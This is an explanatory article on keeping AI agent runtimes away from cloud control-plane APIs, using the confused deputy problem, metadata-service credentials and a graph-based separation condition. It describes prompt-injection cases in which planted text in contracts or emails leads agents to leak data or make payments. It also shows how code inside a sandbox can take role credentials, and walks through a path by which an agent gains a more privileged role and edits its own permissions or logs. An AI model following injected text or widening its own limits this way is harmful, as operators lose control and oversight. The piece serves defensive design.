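# Keeping AI agent runtimes away from the APIs that manage their infrastructure

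## Control planes, data planes and agent runtimes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and conventional software carries them out. Companies commonly run agents on rented cloud infrastructure, made up of virtual machines, private networks and accounts that a provider creates on request. Companies make these requests through a management API, a programming interface for creating, configuring and deleting those resources. An agent that can call this API may be able to change the machine it runs on, its network rules or its own permissions. Security engineers therefore try to keep agents, and the code and text that agents handle, from reaching the API.

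### The two planes

Engineers took the terms "control plane" and "data plane" from network routers. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules, and its control plane creates and distributes those rules. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies the same split to its own services in *Control planes and data planes*. The control plane consists of the administrative interfaces that create, read, update, delete and list resources, and the data plane does the service's main job.

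AWS's storage service, S3, for example, keeps files ("objects") in named containers ("buckets"). Creating a bucket is control-plane work, and so is changing its access policy, which sets out who may do what with the contents. Reading an object is data-plane work. A program that reads an object gets one file, while a program that rewrites the policy can open the whole bucket to outsiders, and the bucket stays open after the program has stopped.

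A single control-plane request can trigger many steps. When a customer launches a virtual machine, AWS's control plane finds a physical host, allocates network interfaces, prepares a disk volume, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. The result is a new machine with a network connection and an identity, and the restrictions on the machine that sent the request do not necessarily apply to it.

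Administrators usually send these requests through tools rather than writing them by hand. Microsoft says that in Azure, its cloud, every operation in the web portal, the command line or an infrastructure-as-code tool (software that builds infrastructure from a written description) ends in a call to the control plane's APIs. A program with an administrator's credentials can therefore do what the administrator can do through those tools.

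AWS justifies separating control planes from data planes on grounds of performance and availability. Data planes have fewer components, so they fail less often. That doesn't require the two planes to have separate network addresses, and in S3 they usually share them.

### One address for both

A firewall that filters by destination cannot let an agent read files from an S3 bucket while blocking requests to change who may read them. According to AWS's *GetObject* and *PutBucketPolicy* reference pages, requests to read an object and requests to replace the bucket's access policy go to the same host name, made up of the bucket's name and S3's domain. The requests differ in their method and path, but an encrypted connection hides those details from anything between the agent and S3.

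S3 requires different permissions for reading an object and setting a bucket policy, and it refuses a caller that lacks the one it needs. AWS also requires the identity changing a bucket policy to belong to the account that owns the bucket. An agent whose identity belongs to another account therefore cannot change the policy, even if someone has granted it the permission by mistake.

Other services give the planes separate addresses. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, all control-plane requests in Azure go to one central management address, while data-plane requests go to an address specific to the resource. AWS's *Regional and Zonal endpoints for directory buckets* describes a similar pattern for directory buckets, a special class of S3 storage, where bucket-level operations use a regional address and object-level operations use a zonal one. In these cases, a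 firewall can block the management address without blocking access to the data.

An agent that cannot reach any management API can still do serious harm through the data plane. Microsoft gives the example of a lock that prevents users from deleting a database but still lets them delete everything in it through queries. Keeping an agent away from the control plane mainly protects the boundaries around the agent.

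### How providers classify and log the two

Providers build the distinction into their audit logs, which record who did what in an account. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, sorts activity into management events and data events. AWS's *Logging management events* equates management events with control-plane operations, and its *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* classifies all of S3's control-plane operations as management events. Google Cloud has two comparable classes, Admin Activity and Data Access, but its *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* divides operations between them differently.

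| Operation | Plane | AWS log class | Google Cloud log class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a bucket | Control | Management event, on by default | Admin Activity, always on |
| Change a bucket's access policy | Control | Management event, on by default | Admin Activity, always on |
| Read a bucket's access policy | Control | Management event, on by default | Data Access, off by default |
| Read an object | Data | Data event, off by default | Data Access, off by default |

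In the third row, the log categories do not match the split between control plane and data plane. AWS treats reading the configuration as a control-plane operation and logs it with the others. Google Cloud logs it under Data Access, so an intruder can survey a project's storage permissions without leaving a log entry unless the customer has turned on Data Access logs.

AWS's *Logging data events* lists agent runtimes, code interpreters and workload identities among the resource types whose data events a customer must enable one by one, at extra cost. With the default logging settings, an investigator can see that an agent's account created a machine or changed a role, but may not be able to tell which files the agent read beforehand.

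### The parts of a deployed agent

The language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open files or make network connections by itself. The harness is the program that calls the model, passes it the results of earlier actions and carries out the actions it requests. Those actions go through tools, which are functions the harness offers to the model, such as "run this code" or "search this database". A sandbox is an isolated environment for code that nobody has vetted, typically a restricted container or a small virtual machine. A workload identity is the account a running program uses to call cloud services. AWS calls it a role, Google Cloud a service account and Azure a managed identity.

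"Agent runtime" here means the whole environment in which the agent's code, tool calls and generated programs run, whether that is a single container or several machines. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends dividing it between a harness, which handles approvals, audit logs and recovery state, and a sandbox, where the agent edits files and runs commands. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI hosts the harness and customers can run the sandbox on their own infrastructure. When they do, one agent's runtime is managed through two organisations' APIs.

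Suppose a user asks an agent to add up the figures in a spreadsheet stored in an S3 bucket. The harness sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with structured text that names a tool, "run code", and supplies a short program as its input. Nothing runs until the harness parses the reply, applies whatever approval rules the developer has set and hands the program to the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agent service keeps this handover deliberately simple. The harness sends a tool name and an input, and the sandbox returns a string of text.

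The program inside the sandbox needs to fetch the spreadsheet from S3, which requires proof of identity. In a common arrangement, the program first gets temporary credentials for the workload identity from the metadata service, which cloud machines can query at a local address, and signs its request with them. S3 verifies the signature, checks that the identity has permission to read the spreadsheet, and returns it. The program prints a total, the harness passes the total to the model, and the model writes an answer for the user.

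S3 checks the identity and operation in a request but has no information about what led to it. The result is the same whether the user's question or a sentence in a document the agent read earlier prompted the program. If the workload identity also had permission to set bucket policies, a program that set one would reach S3 by the same route and succeed.

### The management APIs around a runtime

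Several management APIs can alter the environment an agent runs in. The identity service's API is the most sensitive because permissions set there control access to the others. According to AWS's *Appendix A*, the service's control plane operations include creating roles and attaching policies to them.

| Management API | What it controls | What a call could do to an agent's confinement |
|---|---|---|
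| Identity | Roles, policies, keys | Give the agent's own identity more permissions |
| Compute | Virtual machines, functions | Start a machine outside the sandbox |
| Network | Subnets, routes, firewall rules | Open a path to a blocked address |
| Container images | The packaged software that a container starts from | Replace the code that the next copy of the agent runs |
| Secrets | Stored passwords, keys and tokens | Change who can read another system's credentials |
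| Logging | What the provider records, and where | Stop or redirect the record of the agent's actions |
| Cluster manager | Containers across a group of machines | Start a container with fewer restrictions |

The distinction between control plane and data plane works poorly for secrets. Fetching a stored password is a data-plane operation under the definitions above, because it is everyday use of an existing resource. But if the password belongs to an administrator, fetching it also gives the agent access to the control plane.

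Agent platforms add their own management API. AWS runs agents on Bedrock AgentCore, and the operations in AWS's *BedrockAgentCoreControl* include creating agent runtimes, code interpreters, workload identities, credential providers and gateways. A caller with all of those permissions could build a second agent with a different identity and different tools. AWS (2026) separately documents a data-plane API for the platform's everyday functions. Classmethod's *AgentCore Runtime VPC Mode Network Requirements Summary* advises adding a private connection to the control plane only where something inside an isolated network has to create, update or delete a runtime. An agent that only does its tasks doesn't need this connection, so operators can close this path with little disruption.

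### Managing one's own infrastructure and managing other infrastructure

Many agents have legitimate reasons to call management APIs. A company may want an agent to resize its test servers or find out why a deployment failed, which the agent can't do without some control-plane access. The danger specific to agents arises when that access extends to the agent's own runtime, including its role, host, image, firewall rules and activity logs.

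If an agent runs in one cloud account and restarts web servers in another, its identity can hold management permissions in the servers' account and none in its own. A bad decision by the agent can then take the web servers down, but it cannot loosen the agent's sandbox or switch off its logs. If the agent runs in the same account as the servers, this separation depends on how narrowly its permissions are written. For example, permission to attach policies to any role in the account covers the agent's own role, and permission to edit any firewall rule covers the rules around its sandbox.

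An agent can also change its own runtime indirectly. An agent that edits infrastructure-as-code files may have no management permissions, but if an automated pipeline builds its runtime from those files, its edits take effect at the next deployment. Whether this counts as access to its own control plane depends on whether a person, or a check the agent cannot alter, can block the edit before it is deployed.

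Even an agent meant for operations work should be kept from managing its own infrastructure. AWS offers separate private endpoints for its DevOps Agent's control-plane actions and runtime operations, so a customer can connect a network to only the runtime endpoint.

### Other uses of the words

Vendors also sell "agent control planes", but they mean something else by the term. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines one as the system that deploys, operates, monitors and governs an organisation's agents, and places the agents themselves in the data plane. AWS's *Employing control planes in agentic environments* uses the term for central management of agents that serve many customers, and places the agents' work in a separate "application plane". *What is an LLM control plane?*, a Mozilla.ai blog post by a developer of such a product, applies the term to software that sets budgets,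 routes and policies for traffic to language models. OpenAI describes the harness as "the control plane around the model".

All of these govern agents or models. The control plane discussed here governs machines, networks and permissions, and it exists whether or not anyone runs an agent. The senses overlap in one respect, because software that deploys agents and holds their credentials also has a management API, and an agent that could reach that API could rewrite the rules it works under.

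Another related subject is the separation of instructions from data inside a prompt. A model receives both as one sequence of text, and researchers are looking for ways to stop it from following instructions that appear in the data. Keeping the runtime away from management APIs limits what the model can do when it follows them anyway.

Prompt injection causes that failure. It happens when the model treats text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. The attacker needs no account on the system, only a way to get the text in front of the agent. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) tells developers to assume such attempts will happen when they design their systems. Anthropic describes an earlier version of its service in which generated code ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to get the model to read its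 own environment, and anyone who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted agent sessions. Anthropic responded by moving the tokens out of the sandbox.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF), which predates prompt injection and does not require a language model, means inducing a server to fetch an address that the requester cannot reach directly. For instance, a website that previews links may fetch a page from its operator's private network if a visitor submits that page's address and the site does not check it. An agent with a tool for fetching web pages can be exploited in the same way. On a cloud machine, the address might belong to the metadata service, whose reply can contain credentials. Prompt injection and SSRF can both produce a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

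## The theoretical argument: authority that can be borrowed

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a customer with no access to the company's billing records destroyed them by asking a trusted program to write a file. Agents that hold cloud permissions can be misused in the same way.

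### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, which was stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output could name a file, and the compiler would write the output there.

Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, including BILL, the billing records.

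One customer learned the name BILL and typed it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to SYSX, found that it was, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX and might want their output there. It could reject the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler the licence,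 and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the permissions of the customer running it, and the licence gave it Tymshare's as well. Its programmers meant it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but they had no way to specify which one a request to the operating system should use.

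Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler had chosen the customer's authority, the request to open BILL would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions covered more than files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

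### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone entitled to pass. For example, a Unix program that asks to open a file does not specify which permission it is relying on. Similarly, a program in the cloud usually signs all its requests with the credentials of one workload identity, whoever prompted them.

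Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, unforgeable references that each identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to supply. UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* give the example of a file descriptor, which is a handle to a file that is already open. If the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with the customer's permissions and passes on the handle, the compiler can write to the file without using its name.

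According to Miller and colleagues, capabilities help because the program has to choose which authority to use and because the name of a resource always comes with the right to access it. Choosing alone is not enough, since a program that tries every authority it holds until one works can still be a confused deputy. Alan Karp defines the term in Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026): "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

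### One cloud customer borrowing another's access

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a cloud version involving a fictional monitoring firm, Example Corp. A company hires Example Corp to track its cloud spending. The company creates a role in its own AWS account, lets Example Corp obtain temporary credentials for that role, and tells Example Corp the role's identifier, which is not a secret. A second customer of Example Corp learns or guesses the identifier and submits it as its own. Example Corp then uses the role to act on the first company's resources at the second customer's request, and AWS allows this because Example Corp has permission to use the role.

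The remedy is an external ID. Example Corp assigns each customer a unique value and sends it whenever it requests a role on that customer's behalf. The first customer adds a condition to its role so that AWS accepts only requests carrying that customer's value. If the second customer submits the first customer's role, Example Corp sends the second customer's value, and AWS refuses the request. Example Corp has to assign the values itself, because customers who chose their own could enter another customer's value. AWS explains on its security blog that the external ID lets the caller assert the circumstances in which it is acting. Tymshare's extra system call let the compiler do much the same.

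AWS's own services can be deputies too. CloudTrail, the logging service, can write logs to an S3 bucket in another account. If the bucket's policy trusts CloudTrail without conditions, anyone who knows the bucket's name can configure CloudTrail in their own account to write there. AWS services therefore attach to their requests details of the resource, account and organisation they are acting for, and the bucket's owner can require that the account be their own. An organisation can also apply such a condition to the buckets in all its accounts with a single policy.

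Another check limits where a token can be used. An identity token is a signed statement of who the caller is, and its "audience" field identifies the service it is meant for. *Defeat the "Confused Deputy" on Cloud Run*, a post on Google's developer forum, demonstrates the check with a mock banking service. Google's platform rejects a valid token with a generic audience and accepts one whose audience is the banking service, so a token stolen from a log viewer wouldn't work at the bank. That scenario is closer to replaying a stolen credential than to Hardy's problem. The check doesn't help if a trusted program requests a token with the correct audience and then uses it on behalf of the wrong person.

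The external ID and source-account conditions work because the deputy has a reliable record of whom it is acting for. Each Example Corp customer has a separate account, so the company knows which customer submitted a role. An agent reading its user's email has no such record of whose instructions it is following. Everything it does runs in the user's session, even when a stranger's email prompted the action.

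### How agents become deputies

A deputy can be confused without having a bug. The formal definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) requires only that a user's request leads the deputy to exercise a privilege the user lacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for its administrative work, so if it runs the query, it lends the employee that access.

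The employee in that example makes the request openly, but in a prompt injection the request is hidden in something the agent reads. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a summary of a confidential contract. One clause in the contract contains an instruction to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address. If the agent can send data there and follows the instruction, the author of the clause has borrowed the agent's authority.

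The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that this problem will persist. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not distinguish instructions from data. The agency advises developers to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection rather than hope for a complete fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

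Software outside the model can still check each action before carrying it out, but popular frameworks leave that to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses calls the policy does not allow. In a test with a mock merchant system, LangChain's default code changed the payout account to an attacker's. A separate policy check blocked the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list.

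In server-side request forgery, the fetching tool is the deputy, even when the model behaves sensibly. A web address is a name, as BILL was, and the authority the tool lends often comes just from its position inside a private network, not from a credential. If the tool returns credentials from the metadata service, whoever receives them may be able to use them without the tool.

An agent can also borrow authority from another service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example involving an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents. A user authorises the orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment tool carries out the request. The tool identifies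 its caller correctly but has no way to detect that the request came from an email. An agent can borrow authority in the same way from a code interpreter that runs under its own role.

| Case | Deputy | Borrowed authority | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model follows text it has read | The agent | The permissions of the agent or its user | Whether the task allows this call with these values |
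| A fetching tool is sent to an internal address | The tool | Access to the private network | Whether the requester may reach this address |
| A weak agent invokes a stronger service | The service | The service's own role | Whether the caller may do this itself |

Agents are harder to analyse than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that the chain of authority runs through people, operators, agents and services. An engineer could have listed the places where the compiler wrote files, but there is no such list for an agent with a general tool for running code.

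### Can better permissions cure the problem?

Most cloud permissions are identity-based. The cloud looks up the caller in a policy, much as an older system looks up a user in an access control list (ACL), which records who may do what with a resource. Tyler Close argues in *ACLs don't* that this model cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because calls from one program to another lose the necessary information. If a customer asks a compiler to write a file, the operating system receives the request from the compiler and has to allow or refuse it without information about what the customer wanted.

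Karp holds a similar view and rejects several common remedies in the mailing-list thread. One is least privilege, which Karp says solves other problems but has nothing to do with confused deputies. Karp is right about the mechanism, because a compiler with fewer permissions can still act as a confused deputy with those it has left. But removing a permission prevents anyone from borrowing it, and the case for keeping management permissions away from agents rests on that.

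There are two replies to the claim that identity-based permissions are beyond repair. The first, from Mao, Li and colleagues (2009), is that the fault lies in enforcement. Existing systems attribute each request to a single party, even though several may have influenced it. A system that tracked all of them could still use ordinary identity-based policies.

The other reply is that capabilities don't stop every attack either. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, tested the idea in a small formal programming language. They count a program as safe if, for every protected location an attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot affect what ends up there or could have written the same content directly. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference to the protected location, as Hardy's customer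 did, but not those in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences only what the deputy writes. For example, a web server may copy a visitor's text into a database the visitor cannot edit.

Many prompt injections are of this second type. An agent that sends payments may legitimately hold a capability for the payment service, so an attacker only needs to influence the amount or the recipient. Capabilities would still help where the injected text names a resource that the agent holds no capability for.

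Rajani and colleagues instead track provenance, meaning where each value came from. Their system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks a write to a protected location if the label is too low. The full version also tracks influence on the program's choices, such as which branch it takes, and stops every confused deputy attack in their language. However, the programmer has to approve exceptions for legitimate influence, such as a customer's source code affecting the compiler's bill.

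Provenance tracking is awkward to apply to a language model because any text in the model's context may influence any part of its output. Once an agent has read an untrusted email, a strict tracker would have to treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. The operator could then block all sensitive actions, approve them one at a time, or find a more precise way to determine what the email could have affected.

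Capabilities also have practical drawbacks. One contributor to *Confused deputy*, another mailing-list discussion, concedes that requiring programs to identify resources only by capability is a severe restriction, and that many normal programs would not meet it even though most of them are not vulnerable in practice.

Neither side has a method that makes a general-purpose agent impossible to confuse, but an operator can still decide which permissions the agent shouldn't have. The permissions that set the agent's own limits are a natural place to start, because every other restriction depends on them. Mellafe Zuvic makes the same point about policy checks. If a model can write or expand the policy that governs its calls, an injection that corrupts a call can corrupt the policy too, so the policy must not depend on the model's output, even indirectly.

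### The separation condition as a graph

The indirect routes are easier to see in a graph. Each node is an identity or an action that some identity has permission to take. An identity has an arrow to each action it may take and to any other identity whose credentials it can get. An action has an arrow to an identity if taking the action can make something run, or send a request, under that identity.

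The runtime's limits are its permissions, network rules, image and logs. The separation condition is that no path may lead from the runtime to an action that changes any of them. In symbols, let *r* be the runtime's identity, Reach(*r*) the set of nodes that can be reached from *r* by following arrows, and *L* the set of actions that change the runtime's limits. The condition is

Reach(*r*) ∩ *L* = ∅

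that is, the two sets have nothing in common. *L* should also include starting a less restricted copy of the runtime, since that gets around the limits without editing them.

The method has precedents. Miller and colleagues show that in a capability system where references can travel only along existing connections, a group of programs with no connection to the rest of the system cannot gain one by passing references around. A discussion on Bruce Schneier's security blog, *Windows Access Control*, describes a similar search on Windows for a route from a restricted user to an administrator. One type of user can act as another if it can write to a file that the other routinely runs.

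Suppose a company's agent summarises files under an agent role. The company's engineers use a deployment role to set up and maintain agents. The graph's six nodes are these two roles and four actions.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow | When present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent role | Read input files | The agent needs them for its work | From the start |
| Deployment role | Edit the agent role's permissions | Engineers maintain the agent | From the start |
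| Deployment role | Switch off the agent's logs | Engineers maintain the agent | From the start |
| Create a runtime | Deployment role | The creator chooses the new runtime's code and may give it this role | From the start |
| Agent role | Create a runtime | A developer wants the agent to start helpers for large jobs | Added later |

At first, the agent role can reach only one other node, "read input files". The condition holds, even though dangerous permissions exist elsewhere in the account. Then a developer adds the permission in the last row, and the agent role can reach all five other nodes. One of the new paths is:

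Agent role → Create a runtime → Deployment role → Edit the agent role's permissions

The agent can start a second runtime under the deployment role and have it give the agent role more permissions. A reviewer who looked only at the agent role's policy would find permission to read files and create runtimes, but not to edit roles or logs. As with Hardy's compiler, a new permission has made an existing arrangement unsafe.

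The company can block this path by removing the agent's permission to create runtimes and having a separate service start the helpers. It can also restrict the roles that a new runtime may receive, so that helpers always run under the agent role or a weaker one. Helpers would then need the same network rules and logging as the original agent, or the agent could escape its limits by creating a helper.

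The graph simplifies real permissions a little, since creating a runtime under another role may require two permissions together, one to create it and one to assign the role. A search that treats either as sufficient will raise some false alarms, but this won't make it miss a path. The search is simple, but listing the arrows is difficult. A confused deputy adds an arrow that appears in no permission list. If the agent can get a deployment service to act on its request, there is an arrow from the agent to whatever that service can do. In the mailing-list thread, Matt Rice similarly describes confused systems as having extra, unintended edges between parties.

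A person can also provide an arrow. If an administrator approves every change the agent proposes, the agent can in effect change its own permissions. The graph describes the system at one moment, so the company has to repeat the search whenever a role, policy or service changes.

### Limits of the argument

Separation leaves the data plane open, so an agent can still misuse data it has permission to read. Suppose an agent reads confidential bug reports and posts comments on a public website, both as part of its job. An injected instruction can make it put a confidential report in a comment. The agent never calls a management API and uses only permissions it needs.

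Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Their system, DelegateGuard, checks every action that moves data against a grant, which lists the permitted purpose, types of data, operations and destinations. An agent that delegates work can narrow the grant but not widen it. They show that no monitor of this kind can prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see, unless it also examines the content or amount of data.

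They tested what such a monitor can do within that limit. They built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to hide an instruction and three kinds of violation. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and another did so in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. In a separate study of 90 multi-turn runs, it reduced the leakage rate from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed their tasks.

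The separation condition does not depend on why an agent misbehaves. Mellafe Zuvic makes this argument about policy checks on tool calls, which treat a harmful call the same way whether it comes from an injected instruction or from a model tampered with during training. The reasoning also applies to honest mistakes and to a model pursuing its own goal. If no path leads to the agent role's permissions, the agent cannot change them, whatever the cause.

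The cause does affect how complete the graph has to be. An agent acting in error will probably stumble only on short, obvious paths, such as a permission it should not have had. An attacker, or a model pursuing its own goal, may search for longer paths, including ones nobody has listed, such as one through an unknown flaw in the sandbox. A search of the company's permissions would not reveal that flaw.

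## Published designs: identities and credentials

Every path in such a graph starts from the runtime's identity, so an operator needs to know how the runtime gets credentials for that identity and which requests the cloud will accept with them. Cloud providers document both in detail. Documentation describes how a service should behave, so it can't rule out bugs, but providers also use it to tell customers what their safeguards don't cover.

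### The metadata service

A program in the cloud signs its requests with credentials. If a developer stores a permanent key on the machine for this purpose, a thief who copies the key can use it until someone revokes it. The metadata service avoids this by supplying temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, the process on an AWS virtual machine works as follows:

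1. An administrator attaches a role to the machine.
2. A program on the machine sends a web request to the metadata service, asking for the role's credentials. The service has a fixed local address, 169.254.169.254, which only software on the machine can reach.
3. The service returns two keys, a token and an expiry time.
4. The program uses the keys and the token to sign its requests to S3 and other services.
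5. AWS issues new credentials at least five minutes before the old ones expire, and the program fetches them in the same way.

AWS's software libraries do the fetching and signing automatically, so a developer may never notice these steps.

In the original version of the service, IMDSv1, one plain request is enough to get the credentials. The service's local address is meant to keep outsiders away, but it does not protect against server-side request forgery (SSRF). AWS warns customers about programs that fetch addresses for other people, such as proxies and web page validators. The credentials also work away from the machine, so anyone who has both keys and the token can sign requests until the credentials expire.

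### The Capital One breach

In 2019 an intruder took more than 100 million credit applications from Capital One, an American bank, by this route. *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (Krebs on Security, 2019) describes the attack, citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation. Capital One ran a web application firewall, a program that filters incoming web traffic, on a machine at AWS. Because of a configuration mistake, the firewall relayed the intruder's requests to the metadata service, which returned the credentials of the firewall's role. That role could list and read the files in the bank's storage buckets.

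The firewall was a confused deputy whose authority came from running on the machine. It should not have relayed the request, and its role should not have had access to the files, since a program that filters traffic has no obvious need to read credit applications. Reading files is a data-plane operation, so keeping the role away from management APIs would not have protected the data.

In June 2022, a jury convicted the Capital One intruder, a former Amazon employee, of seven federal crimes. According to *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (Burnson, 2022), prosecutors said the intruder had built a tool to search for misconfigured AWS accounts and had broken into those of more than 30 customers, including Capital One. The intruder also used stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

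Amazon and its critics disagreed about who was responsible. Amazon told Krebs on Security that the misconfigured firewall was the cause, not the underlying infrastructure. When Senator Ron Wyden asked about AWS's role, Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, answered that server-side request forgery was not the "primary factor", as Banking Dive reported, and that abuse of permissions had made the breach worse. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. In a letter quoted by Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon knew or should have known about the weakness, and that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier.

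The customer had made the mistakes, as Amazon said, but the metadata service gave credentials in reply to any request from the machine, so a mistake in one firewall exposed everything the firewall's role could read. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, suggested at the time that AWS require extra identifying information in each request, as Google already did. AWS changed the design within months.

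### The session token and the hop limit

AWS released IMDSv2, the second version of its instance metadata service, in November 2019. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains the changes, though it still describes the first version as "fully secure".

Under IMDSv2, a program must first open a session by sending a PUT request. The service returns a session token, which the program must include in every later request. A session lasts up to six hours, and its token works only from the machine where the session began. The role credentials that the program then obtains are not restricted to that machine.

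The extra step defeats several common faults:

| Fault | Why the attacker usually fails under IMDSv2 |
|---|---|
| A firewall relays outsiders' requests | Most such firewalls do not pass on PUT requests |
| A misconfigured proxy forwards outsiders' requests | Proxies normally add a header giving the original caller's address, and the service issues no token to a request with that header |
| A web application has an SSRF flaw | The attacker needs to send a PUT request, read the token and attach it to a second request |
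| The machine forwards network traffic like a router | The hop limit stops the token from leaving the machine |

AWS argues that its version is stronger than the simpler fix of requiring a fixed header in each request, because many SSRF flaws let an attacker set headers as well as the address. It says the new steps stop the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws it analysed, but gives no figures.

The hop limit uses a counter that every network packet carries. Each device that forwards the packet subtracts one and discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. IMDSv2 sends its session token in packets with a counter of one, so the token reaches programs on the machine but goes no further.

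Containers complicate this, because traffic to a container often takes an extra hop and a limit of one can cut it off. AWS lets customers set any limit from 1 to 64, according to its *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*. Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's own operating system, requires IMDSv2 but sets the limit to 2 so that containers can use the service, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. This default is convenient for ordinary software, but it may let untrusted code obtain the host machine's credentials if the container is an agent's sandbox.

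Customers can also leave the old version, IMDSv1, running. AWS accepts both versions unless the launch settings, the account or the machine image specifies one. Launch settings take priority over the account's defaults, so a developer can turn IMDSv1 back on unless another policy forbids it. Anyone with the right permission can change the settings of a running machine. Customers can switch the metadata service off, but programs that depend on it will stop working. AWS labels credentials with the version that supplied them, so a less drastic option is to have a bucket refuse credentials that came from IMDSv1.

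### Code that is already inside

IMDSv2 doesn't stop code already running on the machine, including a program written by an agent, from getting a session token. AWS explains that customers don't need to distribute the token because software on the machine "gets it for itself".

An injected instruction may direct an agent to the metadata service. If the agent's only tool fetches web pages, IMDSv2 will probably block the attempt, because such a tool typically sends one simple request and cannot supply a token. If the agent can run code, it can write a program that opens a session and requests the credentials, as legitimate software does. The hop limit may still stop the program if it runs in a container, but not if it runs directly on the machine.

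Agent platforms also expose credentials through metadata services. AWS's AgentCore runs each session in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own metadata service. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, "any code or actor running inside the VM" can obtain the role's credentials from it, whichever network mode the customer chooses. This access is intended, and is separate from the faults that security testers have found in the service.

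An operator should therefore assume that an agent able to run code can use its role without going through the tools its developers provided. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* repeats the warning and tells customers to limit the role. It also advises giving the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent have. Otherwise, an employee could use the agent to do things that the employee's own account doesn't allow.

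### Execution roles on AWS

Each AgentCore runtime has an execution role, which the customer can choose. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* includes a trust policy that allows only the AgentCore service to use the role, and only when the service acts for the customer's own account. AWS recommends the same safeguard against confused deputies for CloudTrail.

The sample permissions on the same page are broader than many agents need. They let an agent call any foundation model on AWS's Bedrock service and download any container image in the account's region. They also let it change the access policy on its own logs, which is control-plane work. Another permission lets it request a token for a user by supplying a user ID that AgentCore does not verify. AWS advises customers to deny this permission wherever the application has a signed token that proves who the user is.

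AWS's starter toolkit creates a role if the developer doesn't supply one. For production, AWS's *Runtime Permissions* recommends replacing the general permissions with ones limited to named models and a single image repository. AWS's newer command-line tool also generates policies, which AWS says are for development and testing only. The agent works with the generated settings, so developers don't have to replace them.

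AWS also recommends giving each tool its own temporary credentials. The agent's code requests credentials for a second role and attaches a session policy, which can only reduce that role's permissions. For example, a tool that only looks things up can receive read-only credentials.

This design relies on the agent's own code to request the restriction. Other code in the runtime could take the execution role's credentials from the metadata service and request the second role without a session policy. Session policies can therefore contain a mistaken tool call, but they will not contain hostile code unless a program outside the runtime makes the request. The second role also needs narrow permissions of its own.

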